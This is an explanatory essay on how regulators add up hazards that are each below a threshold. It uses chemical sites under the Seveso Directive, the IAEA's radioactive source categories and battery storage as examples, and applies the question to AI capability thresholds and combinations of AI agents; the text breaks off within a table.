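# Adding up hazards that are each below the threshold: chemicals, radioactive sources, computers and AI systems

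## Why a threshold for single items is not enough

In safety regulation, a threshold is the quantity or capability at which stricter controls begin to apply. Governments set thresholds for stored chemicals, radioactive material, cash deposits, land clearance and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. A scheme with several thresholds divides hazards into tiers, which some regulators call categories, and each tier carries a fixed set of duties. British law on chemical sites has two tiers. According to the Health and Safety Executive's guidance page *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a site takes on lower-tier duties if it has enough dangerous substances to pass the lower threshold, and upper-tier duties if it has enough to pass the higher one.

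Tiers let a regulator spend its money and its inspectors' time where the danger is greatest. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ranks radioactive sources in five categories in its 2005 guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*. A few minutes near an unshielded Category 1 source may kill, while a Category 5 source is unlikely to be dangerous to anyone. The IAEA acknowledges that the boundaries between categories rest largely on consensus judgement, and it advises against finer divisions because they would imply more precision than the method has.

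Thresholds also spare small operators. Ireland once required an environmental assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. The stated aim of the threshold was to separate commercial extraction from farmers traditionally cutting turf for their own needs. An assessment would have cost more than the farmers' turf could justify.

A threshold of this kind usually applies to one item at a time, such as a tank, a source or a project. Many items can then each be below the limit while their combined effect is well above it.

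### Accumulation and splitting

The European Commission challenged the peat limit and several others before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). A 1985 directive required an assessment of any project likely to have significant effects on the environment, and it allowed member states to set thresholds for certain classes of project. Ireland had set its threshold for land reclamation at 100 hectares. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a 1996 survey counted 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares in total. The average site covered a little over 4 hectares, and none was assessed. Bulldozers levelled the limestone pavement and destroyed holy wells and ancient field systems.

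Ireland replied that some 250 hectares was insignificant in an area of about 30,000, and that the Commission had not shown any actual abuse of the thresholds. The court held that the clearances, taken together, were likely to have significant effects, and that a defect in the wording of the law was enough to establish a breach, without proof that it had caused damage. The court said that a threshold exists to help officials examine a project's characteristics, and that a state may not use one to exempt a whole class of projects in advance unless all the exempted projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects.

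The Burren is an example of accumulation, in which the total can become large without anyone trying to evade the threshold. A developer can also reach the same total on purpose by splitting a large project into several small ones, and the court faulted Ireland for allowing this too. The Irish rule for new forests partly prevented it. The 70-hectare limit counted the new planting together with any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, so a single developer gained little by planting in instalments. But neighbouring developers who each stayed under 70 hectares could together have planted an entire protected bog.

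Banking law treats splitting in the most detail. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers break their cash into smaller sums to avoid the report, an offence called structuring. The definition in *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners is deliberately wide. It covers one or more transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes a case in which a man handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 to deposit in two accounts. When the teller began to prepare the report, the man took back $100 from each stack. Prosecutors won a conviction by showing that he knew about the reporting requirement.

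Such cases are hard because purpose has to be proved. The bank regulators give the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, and they tell banks not to assume that this is structuring. The customer may be structuring or may run a shop. A rule that added up each customer's deposits over a week would cover both kinds of customer without any inquiry into motive, but it would also produce more reports on shopkeepers. One rule can address both accumulation and splitting because the arithmetic is the same. Splitting is harder to catch, though, because the person doing it will look for whatever the rule leaves out of the total.

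### The sum of ratios

For items of the same kind, the remedy is ordinary addition: find the total and compare it with the threshold. Items of different kinds need one more step, since a tonne of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. Regulators therefore divide each quantity by its own threshold before they add:

q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + … + qₙ/Tₙ ≥ 1

Here q₁ is the quantity of the first item and T₁ is the threshold for that item alone, and so on for all n items. If the total, called the sum of ratios, is 1 or more, the stricter tier applies to the whole collection. Depending on the field, regulators also call this method the summation rule, the unity rule or the sum of fractions.

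A hypothetical site holds three chemicals: 20 tonnes of A, which has a threshold of 50 tonnes; 80 tonnes of B, with a threshold of 200; and 3 tonnes of C, with a threshold of 10. The ratios are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. Each chemical is below half its threshold, so a rule for single items would not put the site in the stricter tier. But the ratios add up to 1.1, so the stricter tier applies under a rule that sums them.

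An inspector could have learned very little from the raw total of 103 tonnes, but the ratios make the chemicals comparable. One tonne of C counts as much as 5 tonnes of A or 20 tonnes of B, because each amount is a tenth of that chemical's threshold. The operator can bring the sum below 1 by removing 2 tonnes of C, which lowers it to 0.9, whereas removing 2 tonnes of B lowers it by only 0.01.

Dividing each quantity by its threshold is sound only if every threshold represents the same level of danger. Suppose that level is H, so that 50 tonnes of A, 200 tonnes of B and 10 tonnes of C are equally dangerous. Suppose also that the danger from each chemical rises in proportion to its quantity, and that the separate dangers add. The total danger at the site is then 0.4H + 0.4H + 0.3H, or 1.1H. In general, the total danger is H multiplied by the sum of the ratios, so it reaches H exactly when the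 sum reaches 1.

Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Regulators may have been more cautious about one substance than another, or considered a different injury. The danger may increase faster than the quantity, or the substances may interact. The IAEA divides the activity of each radioactive source by a "D value", the activity at which that radionuclide could cause severe injury if the source were not under control, so that every ratio refers to the same kind of harm.

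The formula is widely used. The rule on workplace air in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires employers to divide the concentration of each contaminant by its own exposure limit and add the results. The total may not exceed 1, so a total of exactly 1 is acceptable in a US factory. Under the Seveso Directive, which the EU (2012) adopted to prevent major chemical accidents, a total of exactly 1 brings a site into the tier.

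### Four choices in every such rule

The formula leaves four matters for the rule's writer to settle, and the first is what quantity to measure and over what period. The Seveso rule uses the largest quantity likely to be on the site at any one time. For a single contaminant in workplace air, the US regulations use an average over eight hours. A worker who breathes 150 parts per million for two hours, 75 for two hours and 50 for four has an average exposure of 81.25, which is acceptable under a limit of 100 even though the first two hours were well above it. The wrong choice can make a dangerous pattern look safe. A peak makes sense where one accident could involve everything on the site, while an average suits harm that builds slowly.

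The regulator must also set an aggregation boundary, which determines which items count together. The Seveso boundary is the establishment, while Part 37 of the US nuclear regulations groups radioactive sources that sit behind a single physical barrier. The Irish forestry rule used ownership and adjacency, so neighbouring projects by different developers were not counted together. A narrow boundary makes splitting easy. A very wide one includes items that could never act together, and it may leave nobody responsible for the total. If Ireland had set the boundary around the whole Burren, it would still have had to decide which of the landowners of the 59 sites should pay for an assessment.

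A de minimis rule leaves out items too small to be worth counting, so that a chemical plant does not have to track every tin of paint. But the cut-off recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. If a rule ignores any substance at or below 2 per cent of its threshold, a site could hold fifty different substances at exactly 2 per cent, which add up to a full threshold, and none of them would be counted. The Seveso rule has a 2 per cent cut-off, but it applies only where the substance's location means that it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

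The last choice is which kinds of harm to sum separately. Poisoning, explosion and river pollution are different events, so half the threshold for one plus half the threshold for another does not necessarily add up to a full threshold for either. The Seveso rule therefore has separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and any one of them can trigger the tier. In the invented example, if A and B are toxic to people and C is harmful only to fish, the sums are 0.8 and 0.3 instead of a combined 1.1, and the site stays in the lower tier.

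### Additive and conjunctive hazards

None of these choices helps unless the hazards add. A hazard is additive if it grows in proportion to the sum of its parts' normalised quantities. Acetaminophen, a painkiller also called paracetamol, is an example. According to *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, consumer advice from the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 600 medicines contain it, and the maximum recommended adult dose is 4,000 milligrams a day across all of them. Someone who takes 2,400 milligrams in a flu remedy and 2,000 in headache tablets on the same day stays below the limit with each product, but the total is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 times the limit. The doses add because the liver receives the same drug from each product, and too much can cause severe liver damage.

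A conjunctive hazard appears only when certain different parts are present together. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains that household bleach and ammonia react to give off chloramines, toxic gases that can cause chest pain, shortness of breath and fluid in the lungs. Bleach mixed with an acid gives off chlorine, according to the same source. Vinegar is an acid and some glass cleaners contain ammonia, so many kitchens have the ingredients. The Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations* describes such products as safe when used alone.

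A sum of ratios is a poor guide when the hazard comes from two substances reacting. Ten bottles of bleach produce no chloramine without ammonia, but one bottle of each can fill a small bathroom with gas. The danger depends on whether both are present and can mix, so the usual precaution is to keep them apart. Chemical regulators have made some allowance for this. In its *FAQs by Regulation*, Britain's HSE answers "Possibly, yes" to the question of whether a site below the threshold could come into scope because of substances that might be present after a loss of control. That test covers what a site could produce in an accident, which a count of the stock in its tanks would not include.

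### The question for AI

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product that combines one or more models with other components. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface and web access. A tool is something that a model can use to do a task, such as a web browser or a memory store. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a law or a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic,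 the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at that company.

Training compute is a property of one model, and it leaves out much of what the model can later do. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use. Capability thresholds are closer to the hazard itself, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds that they do not usually account for compounding capabilities, such as one ability at x per cent of its critical level together with another at y per cent. For chemicals, a sum of ratios accounts for such combinations.

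It is less clear whether a sum is the right way to fill this gap for AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the general ability to do any task humans can routinely perform may first appear in a group of AI agents (models that use tools to pursue goals), none of which has it alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth hands out the tasks and writes the summary. This thought experiment about an ordinary office task is not evidence of danger, but the agents combine more like bleach and ammonia than like painkillers, because four agents that could only search for filings could not do the analysis.

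The connections between items may matter as much as the items themselves. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agent populations, concludes that an operator can make the whole system coordinate by improving only the routing and communication between agents. Tests of each agent would show no change. For the most serious harms, even the basic structure of the steps leading to them is in dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the development of a biological weapon stage by stage, leaves open whether certain stages have several interchangeable routes or are chokepoints that an attacker must pass. Blocking one tool achieves little if the routes are interchangeable, but if a stage is a chokepoint, the single tool that gets an attacker through it may matter more than any total across tools.

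The question for AI is therefore whether models, tools and scaffolds that each fall below a threshold should trigger the stricter controls when someone combines them. If so, a regulator would also need to decide whether to add them up or look for particular combinations.

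## The Seveso Directive: adding up chemicals on one site

In July 1976 an accident at a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Six years later the European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents, and that law and its successors are named after the town. The current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), is known as Seveso III and applies the sum of ratios on a large scale. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists 11,059 establishments under the directive in 2022, 34 per cent of them in Germany. The most common activities are power supply, fuel storage, and wholesale and retail trade, so many of the sites are depots rather than chemical works.

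An establishment is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. It may contain several installations, which are technical units such as a warehouse or a reactor with its pipework. The thresholds, which the directive calls qualifying quantities, apply to the establishment as a whole.

Annex I sets these thresholds in two lists. The first covers categories of hazard, such as flammable gases, and the second covers 48 named entries, such as chlorine. If a substance falls under both, the named threshold normally applies. Most entries have a lower-tier and an upper-tier threshold, and the figures range from 1 kilogram for dioxins to 50,000 tonnes for some flammable liquids. A few of the most toxic substances have only an upper-tier threshold. A site that reaches 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984,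 therefore goes from having no duties under the directive to having the full set.

### What each tier requires

Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. They send a notification listing the substances, their quantities, and the site's activity and surroundings. They also write a major-accident prevention policy, review it at least every five years, and tell the authorities in advance about any significant change in stock or process.

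An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report. In it, the operator must identify the possible major accidents, show that it has taken the measures needed to prevent them, and give the authority enough information to decide what others may build nearby. The operator of a new site must submit the report before construction or operation starts, and the authority can prohibit the site from opening. The operator draws up an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities draw up one for the area around it. People who could be affected, as well as schools and hospitals, must receive safety instructions without having to ask for them.

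Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. The duties are not always met. The European Commission found that 96 per cent of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or permission to go without one. It also found that in 2022 authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the existing plans in the previous three years. Member states mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for the missed tests.

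About 43 per cent of establishments are in the upper tier. A very small change in stock can raise an operator's sum from 0.99 to 1 and bring a new set of duties, so the details of what goes into the sum matter.

### What goes into the sum

Under Note 3 to Annex I, operators count the peak stock present or likely to be present. If a depot normally holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and receives another 5 tonnes before using any of it, the depot has to count 11 tonnes. This is above the lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes, and it counts even if the depot holds that much for only a few days a year.

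The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) confirms that there is no exemption for short periods. The group discusses the directive with the Commission, and its answers are not legally binding but are meant to make practice uniform. It advises that a site whose stock briefly falls below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, because it would otherwise have to resubmit its notifications and safety reports.

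One of its examples is a warehouse that holds 20 tonnes of substances in the most severe toxicity category. The operator claims that 16 of those tonnes are in transit and therefore fall under the directive's exemption for transport. The thresholds for this category are 5 and 20 tonnes, so the warehouse is in the upper tier if all 20 tonnes count but has no duties if only 4 do. The expert group rejects the claim because the warehouse exists to store dangerous goods and always has 20 tonnes of them, even though the consignments change. The group does accept that airports need not count fuel in the tanks of parked aircraft, but they must count the kerosene in their own storage and pipes.

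Note 3 also contains the 2 per cent de minimis rule, which leaves a substance out of the calculation if the site holds no more than 2 per cent of the relevant threshold and keeps it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. Ammonia has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, so its cut-off is 1 tonne in the lower-tier calculation and 4 tonnes in the upper-tier one.

The wording of the note suggests that the 2 per cent refers to the site's entire stock of the substance, but the Seveso Expert Group reads it as allowing an operator with 40 tonnes of ammonia in a main tank to leave out an isolated store of 1 tonne. This reading partly defeats the purpose of adding up the quantities. Taken literally, it would let a site leave out twenty isolated stores of 1 tonne each, or 20 tonnes in all.

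The location condition limits this, since the stores would need to be far enough from everything else not to start an accident there. But the condition covers only the risk that the small store could set off the large tank, so a store can meet it even if a fire at the large tank could reach the store and add its contents to the cloud.

If a site is in scope for other reasons, the expert group says its safety report must still mention the small stores covered by the de minimis rule and explain why they do not present a major-accident hazard.

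### The lower-tier and upper-tier sums

Note 4 applies where no single substance reaches its own threshold. The operator calculates one sum with the upper-tier thresholds and, if the result is below 1, a second sum with the lower-tier thresholds. Consider a site with 8 tonnes of bromine, 4 tonnes of chlorine and 15 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, all of which are toxic to breathe:

| Substance | Quantity (t) | Lower-tier threshold (t) | Lower-tier ratio | Upper-tier threshold (t) | Upper-tier ratio |
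|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromine | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.080 |
| Chlorine | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 25 | 0.160 |
| Ammonia | 15 | 50 | 0.30 | 200 | 0.075 |
| Sum | | | 1.10 | | 0.315 |

The site is a lower-tier establishment, although each of the three substances is below half its lower-tier threshold. If the operator tripled the stock of all three, the upper-tier sum would be 0.945, still below the cutoff of 1, although the bromine and the chlorine would then each exceed their own lower-tier thresholds.

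Operators have to make this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, which can mean six sums across the two tiers. The table gives the health sums. Under the EU's harmonised classifications, all three substances are also very toxic to aquatic life, so the lower-tier sum for environmental hazards is 1.1 as well. The lower-tier sum for physical hazards is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, because chlorine counts as an oxidising gas and ammonia as a flammable one, while bromine has no relevant physical hazard.

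The separate sums can also keep a site out of scope. A site with 8 tonnes of bromine and 35 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) has lower-tier ratios of 0.4 and 0.7. Bromine counts towards the health and environmental sums because it poisons people and fish, so each of those is 0.4. LPG counts towards the physical sum because it burns and explodes, so that sum is 0.7. All three are below 1, so the directive does not apply, although a single sum would give 1.1.

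This is reasonable if the two hazards are independent, since a partly full LPG tank does not make bromine more poisonous, but less reasonable if the tanks are next to each other, because an LPG explosion could break open the bromine tank. The de minimis rule takes account of one substance setting off another, but the sums do not, so the directive accounts for this kind of accident more fully for a few drums than for 35 tonnes of LPG.

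The sums also leave out reactions between chemicals. Chlorine and ammonia can react to form nitrogen trichloride, which is explosive. The site in the table has a physical sum of 0.7 whether its chlorine and ammonia are stored far apart or next to each other. The site is in scope anyway, so its operator has to address the reaction under the general duty to prevent major accidents. A site with 3 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of ammonia has a health sum of 0.5, so the directive would not require its operator to consider the reaction.

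### Substances with several hazards

Many substances belong to more than one hazard group, and Note 6 determines which threshold to use. When the operator tests a substance on its own, it uses the lowest threshold among all the substance's classifications. When it adds substances together, it uses each substance's lowest threshold within the hazard group being summed.

The expert group's answers include white phosphorus, which catches fire in air, is highly toxic and harms aquatic life. The lower-tier thresholds for those categories are 50, 50 and 100 tonnes, so a stock of 20 tonnes adds 0.4 to the physical sum, 0.4 to the health sum and 0.2 to the environmental sum.

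The de minimis rule also applies to each hazard group separately. An isolated store of 1.5 tonnes of white phosphorus is 3 per cent of the threshold for fire and toxicity but only 1.5 per cent of the threshold for aquatic harm, so the operator has to include it in the first two sums but may leave it out of the third.

The conditions of use can also change the threshold. Another of the expert group's examples is a plant with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable solvent, at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes at raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The group treats these as three different substances, with lower-tier thresholds of 5,000, 50 and 10 tonnes. The lower-tier sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, and the upper-tier sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25. If the group had applied the strictest threshold to the whole stock, the plant would have had about a hundred times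 the upper-tier quantity. Treating them separately is sensible because heating a few tonnes of the liquid in one building does not make a cold storage tank elsewhere more dangerous. An inspector therefore needs to know how the operator uses each substance as well as how much there is.

### Whether the ratios measure the same danger

The sum assumes that danger rises in proportion to quantity and that all the thresholds in each tier represent the same level of danger. The figures in Annex I allow a simple check of these assumptions. Suppose that one tonne of a substance carries a danger d, and that the lower and upper tiers begin at total dangers of H₁ and H₂. The substance's two thresholds should then be H₁/d and H₂/d. Because d cancels out, the ratio of the upper threshold to the lower should be H₂/H₁ for every substance.

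In the actual figures, the ratio of the upper-tier threshold to the lower-tier one varies by substance: it is 2 for fluorine, 2.5 for chlorine, 4 for ammonia, 5 for bromine and 10 for hydrogen. So one tonne of chlorine counts the same as 5 tonnes of ammonia in the lower-tier sum, but the same as 8 tonnes in the upper-tier sum. The two assumptions therefore cannot both hold throughout the annex, though there may be good reasons for each figure, since the danger from some substances may grow faster than their quantity.

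Some thresholds reflect policy as well as hazard. Petrol and other petroleum products have a lower-tier threshold of 2,500 tonnes, compared with 500 tonnes for methanol, another flammable liquid. The expert group explains that legislators set the petroleum threshold high because the industry's safety technology is highly standardised and they did not want to regulate small petrol stations. A tonne of petrol therefore adds very little to a site's sum, even at sites that are nothing like a petrol station.

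The sum works better as a screening test than as a measure of danger. A site at 1.1 is not necessarily more dangerous than one at 0.9, or 10 per cent more dangerous than one at exactly 1. This is workable under Seveso because the tier only decides how closely the operator and the authorities must examine the site. At least in the upper tier, that examination covers actual accident scenarios.

### Mistakes in the calculation

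The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right inputs is harder. In *COMAH 2015*, Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday (2015) described the difficulties they met at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory while helping to bring in the new rules. People in industry had told them that the aggregation calculations were confusing, even though these had hardly changed under the new directive.

A common error is to use a category's threshold for a substance that has its own. Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine, which has a 10-tonne threshold, and 25 tonnes of unnamed toxic substances from a category with a 50-tonne threshold. The correct health sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1. An operator who applies the 50-tonne threshold to the chlorine too gets 31/50 = 0.62 and wrongly concludes that the site is out of scope.

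The opposite error is to include a named substance in all three sums when it has only one or two of the hazards. Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues advise leaving a substance out of any sum for which it has no relevant classification, and say that chlorine, for example, belongs only in the health and environmental sums. The principle is right, but the example is doubtful because the EU's harmonised list also classifies chlorine as an oxidising gas, which is a physical hazard. If specialists can overlook a classification for a gas as well known as chlorine, a small operator with forty products may well do so too.

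Their advice on gaps in the harmonised list is also open to question. They say that if the list gives no category for a hazard, the operator can treat the substance as harmless in that respect. But the EU's classification regulation requires suppliers to assess for themselves any hazard class that a harmonised entry does not cover. An operator who counted every blank as zero could get a sum that is too low.

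Mixtures are even harder to classify, because a manufacturer rarely has test results for the whole mixture and may lack data on some ingredients. The laboratory's team recommends a cautious default classification when skin and inhalation toxicity data are missing for more than 1 per cent of the mixture, a cut-off they call pragmatic. They estimate that an extremely toxic ingredient could bring a mixture into scope at about 1 per cent if it is toxic through the skin, and at only 0.04 per cent if its vapour is toxic to breathe. An unknown ingredient at half a per cent could therefore bring a mixture into scope without triggering the default classification.

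For doubtful cases, they suggest that the operator repeat the calculation with the stricter classification and check whether the site's tier changes. If the sum goes from 0.3 to 0.4, the uncertainty does not matter. If it goes from 0.9 to 1.2, the operator should either resolve the classification or use the stricter one.

A site can also change tier without taking on any more chemicals, because the EU regularly revises its harmonised list. The directive gives such sites up to two years to produce a safety report.

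### From a distance test to a single operator

The 1982 directive instead applied the thresholds to each installation. It counted a manufacturer's installations together if they were close enough for an accident at one to make an accident at another worse, and it always counted together those less than about 500 metres apart.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) replaced the 1982 directive. It dropped the distance test and instead added up chemicals across an establishment, meaning the whole area under one operator's control. The 2012 directive kept this approach. Two tanks 800 metres apart on the same property now count together, whereas under the 1982 rule they might not have. The change is visible in the official site counts. The European Commission warns that its figures for 1996 and 1999 are not fully comparable with later ones, because some countries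 may have reported several installations on one site individually. It says this explains an apparent fall in the number of sites in 2002.

A rule based on the establishment is easier to administer than a distance test, because one operator knows what is on the site and can be held responsible for the total. But a gas cloud can cross a property line. If one company owned the bromine and chlorine in the earlier example and its neighbour owned the ammonia, their health sums would be 0.8 and 0.3. Neither company would have any duties under the directive, although the chemicals and the distances between them would be the same.

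A company might also create such a division deliberately, by transferring its ammonia tank to a subsidiary and arguing that there are now two operators. The directive defines the operator as whoever operates or controls the establishment or, where national law provides for it, whoever has the decisive economic or technical power. Authorities could therefore disregard a purely formal split, but they would have to show who actually has control.

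### Neighbouring sites and domino effects

Article 9 covers accidents that spread from one site to another, which the directive calls domino effects. The authority must identify establishments, or groups of them, whose location and stocks could make a major accident more likely or more serious. The operators must then exchange information, and each must take account of the overall hazard in its prevention policy and in any safety report or emergency plan it has. They must also cooperate in informing the public and nearby sites the directive doesn't cover.

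This addresses the neighbour problem without adding the sites' stocks together. Two neighbouring lower-tier sites remain lower-tier even if their combined stock would put a single operator in the upper tier, but each operator learns about the other's hazards. That may be more useful than reclassifying the sites, since an operator who knows that the neighbour has a large LPG tank can move bromine away from the fence.

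The article, however, starts with sites already in one of the two tiers. Two neighbouring sites with sums of 0.8 and 0.3 are not establishments for this purpose, and nobody has to consider them together. When a below-threshold site is next to a regulated one, the regulated operator must describe it in the notification if the details are available, and must help keep it informed, but the directive does not require the below-threshold site to disclose anything.

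A fire in Rouen, France, on 26 September 2019 involved a pair of sites like this. It burned through part of an upper-tier plant belonging to Lubrizol, which makes additives for lubricants, and through the adjoining warehouses of Normandie Logistique, which the directive did not cover. Thousands of tonnes of goods burned at each site, and some of those in the warehouses were Lubrizol's own products. Lubrizol maintained that the fire had begun outside its premises. Counting the two sites together would not have changed Lubrizol's tier, which was already the upper one. It could have brought in the warehouse company, which kept a large stock of combustible goods next to a major hazard but had no duties under the directive.

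### The American alternative: connected vessels

US law draws the boundary around a process rather than a site. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treats any group of interconnected vessels as a single process. Separate vessels also count as part of that process if they are close enough that a hazardous chemical in them could be involved in the same release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same definition in its programme for preventing chemical accidents.

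This is closer to the way accidents happen. Two tanks joined by a pipe count together because one leak could release the contents of both. Two isolated tanks at opposite ends of a large site do not, although Seveso would add them together. The drawback is that someone has to judge which vessels could be involved in the same release, whereas the boundary of a Seveso site is usually already on record.

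The American rules are weaker than the Seveso Directive when a site holds different substances, because OSHA and the EPA generally compare each listed toxic chemical with its own threshold and do not add the ratios. OSHA's thresholds are 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia. A process with 1,000 pounds of chlorine and 8,000 pounds of ammonia has ratios of 0.67 and 0.8, which add up to 1.47, but neither chemical brings the process under OSHA's standard. Flammables are a partial exception, because OSHA sets one threshold of 10,000 pounds for flammable gases and liquids as a class.

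American regulators can combine vessels according to how they are connected, but they will miss a site that holds several chemicals, each at half its threshold. European regulators will catch that site, but they will also count tanks that could never affect each other. A rule could use the American method to decide which vessels to count together and the European method to add up their contents, though operators would then have to get both the engineering judgement and the classifications right.

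### Battery storage sites

Large batteries have raised the question of whether some items belong in the sum. A battery energy storage system stores electricity for the grid in rows of containers filled with lithium-ion cells. A single cell holds very little hazardous material, but a site can have hundreds of thousands of them. Cells that overheat and burn can give off flammable gases and highly toxic hydrogen fluoride.

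The Irish government holds that these sites fall outside the directive. A ministerial answer published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), relies on the EU's classification regulation, under which a battery is not a substance or a mixture. A battery therefore cannot be a dangerous substance, so batteries do not count toward the directive's thresholds.

The treatment of fireworks supports this reading. Fireworks are manufactured articles too, but legislators expressly included explosive articles in Note 8 and did not do the same for batteries. Under Note 8, operators count the explosive inside the article, or the weight of the whole article if they do not know how much explosive it contains. The Seveso Expert Group describes this use of net content as unique to explosive and pyrotechnic articles.

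The opposing argument starts from Article 3, which counts a dangerous substance as present if it is reasonable to foresee that a loss of control could generate it in quantities at or above the thresholds. On this view, how a battery is classified in normal use does not matter, because a battery fire is a foreseeable loss of control and can produce hydrogen fluoride, which is a dangerous substance.

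Whether the argument succeeds at a given site depends on how much gas a fire could release. Hydrogen fluoride is in the most severe toxicity category, with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. Suppose, for illustration, that burning cells release 50 grams for every kilowatt-hour of capacity. A site of 100 megawatt-hours would produce 5 tonnes if every cell burned, which is just enough for the lower tier. But if the containers are far enough apart for a fire to stay in one of them, and each holds 5 megawatt-hours, the foreseeable release is only 250 kilograms, or 5 per cent of the threshold. The result therefore depends on how many cells could burn in the same accident, which cannot be worked out from the total number on the site.

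The definition refers to generated substances in quantities at or above the thresholds but, unlike the definitions of the two tiers, does not mention the summation rule. It is therefore unclear whether 3 tonnes of foreseeable hydrogen fluoride, a ratio of 0.6, should be added to a ratio of 0.5 for chemicals already in stock. If it should not, the summation rule covers small quantities of stored chemicals but not of chemicals that would form only in an accident.

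France has been preparing separate rules for outdoor lithium battery installations, but the industry was still waiting for the ministerial order in May 2026, according to *Fire and explosion safety of battery energy storage systems BESS*, published that month by the fire-testing company Efectis. The order would come under the battery-charging heading of the French environmental permit system, so the government could impose safety requirements without deciding whether a battery is a dangerous substance. Meanwhile, many companies were turning to international standards. Efectis reports that the latest edition of one of these, NFPA 855, relies increasingly on full-scale fire tests of representative systems, whereas earlier practice relied on data from single cells and modules.

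## The IAEA's aggregate activity ratio for radioactive sources

Legislators set the Seveso thresholds substance by substance, and some of the figures reflect policy as well as danger. For radioactive sources, the IAEA started from a definition of injury and worked out how much of each material could cause it. The resulting categories have no legal force of their own, but national regulators attach duties to them, such as licensing, inspection and security measures. An international code of conduct, which the IAEA cites in its 2005 guide, recommends that every country keep a register of at least its Category 1 and 2 sources.

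### Activity and the D value

A radionuclide is an unstable kind of atom, such as caesium-137, that gives off radiation when it decays. The activity of a source is the number of its atoms that decay each second, measured in becquerels (Bq). One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays a second. Sources with the same activity can differ greatly in danger, because some radionuclides emit far more penetrating radiation than others. On the IAEA's scale, 0.03 TBq of cobalt-60 is as dangerous as 2,000 TBq of tritium.

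Those two figures are D values. A radionuclide's D value is the activity at which an uncontrolled source could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that reduces their quality of life. The IAEA counts disabling hand injuries and burns that need surgery, but not reddened skin or temporary changes in the blood.

The IAEA's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) sets out the accident scenarios behind the D values. If the source stays intact, someone may carry it in a pocket for 10 hours or spend 100 hours in a room with it, one metre away. If it breaks open or burns, people may breathe in the material, swallow it, get it on their skin or stand in a cloud of radioactive gas. D1 is the lowest activity that could cause severe injury from an intact source, and D2 is the lowest for dispersed material. The D value is the smaller of the two.

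Padilla, Olivas and colleagues (2022), a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked through the caesium-137 figure in *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides Considered by the IAEA Code of Conduct*. Radiation dose is the energy that tissue absorbs, measured in grays (Gy), and soft tissue dies at about 25 Gy. A caesium source in a pocket delivers 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ Gy per second for each becquerel. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the dangerous activity is:

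25 ÷ (36,000 × 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ Bq, or 0.12 TBq

The room scenario uses a limit of 1 Gy to the bone marrow and gives 0.29 TBq. Dispersed caesium becomes dangerous only at about 20 TBq. The pocket scenario gives the lowest figure, and the published D value is 0.1 TBq.

The IAEA meant D values to be realistic rather than very cautious. It acknowledges that an amount below the D value can be dangerous, for example if someone deliberately swallows the material.

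### The five categories

The ratio of a source's activity A to its D value, A/D, determines the source's category unless the regulator has a reason to assign a different one.

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Danger of being near the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Irradiators that sterilise food; teletherapy machines for cancer | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
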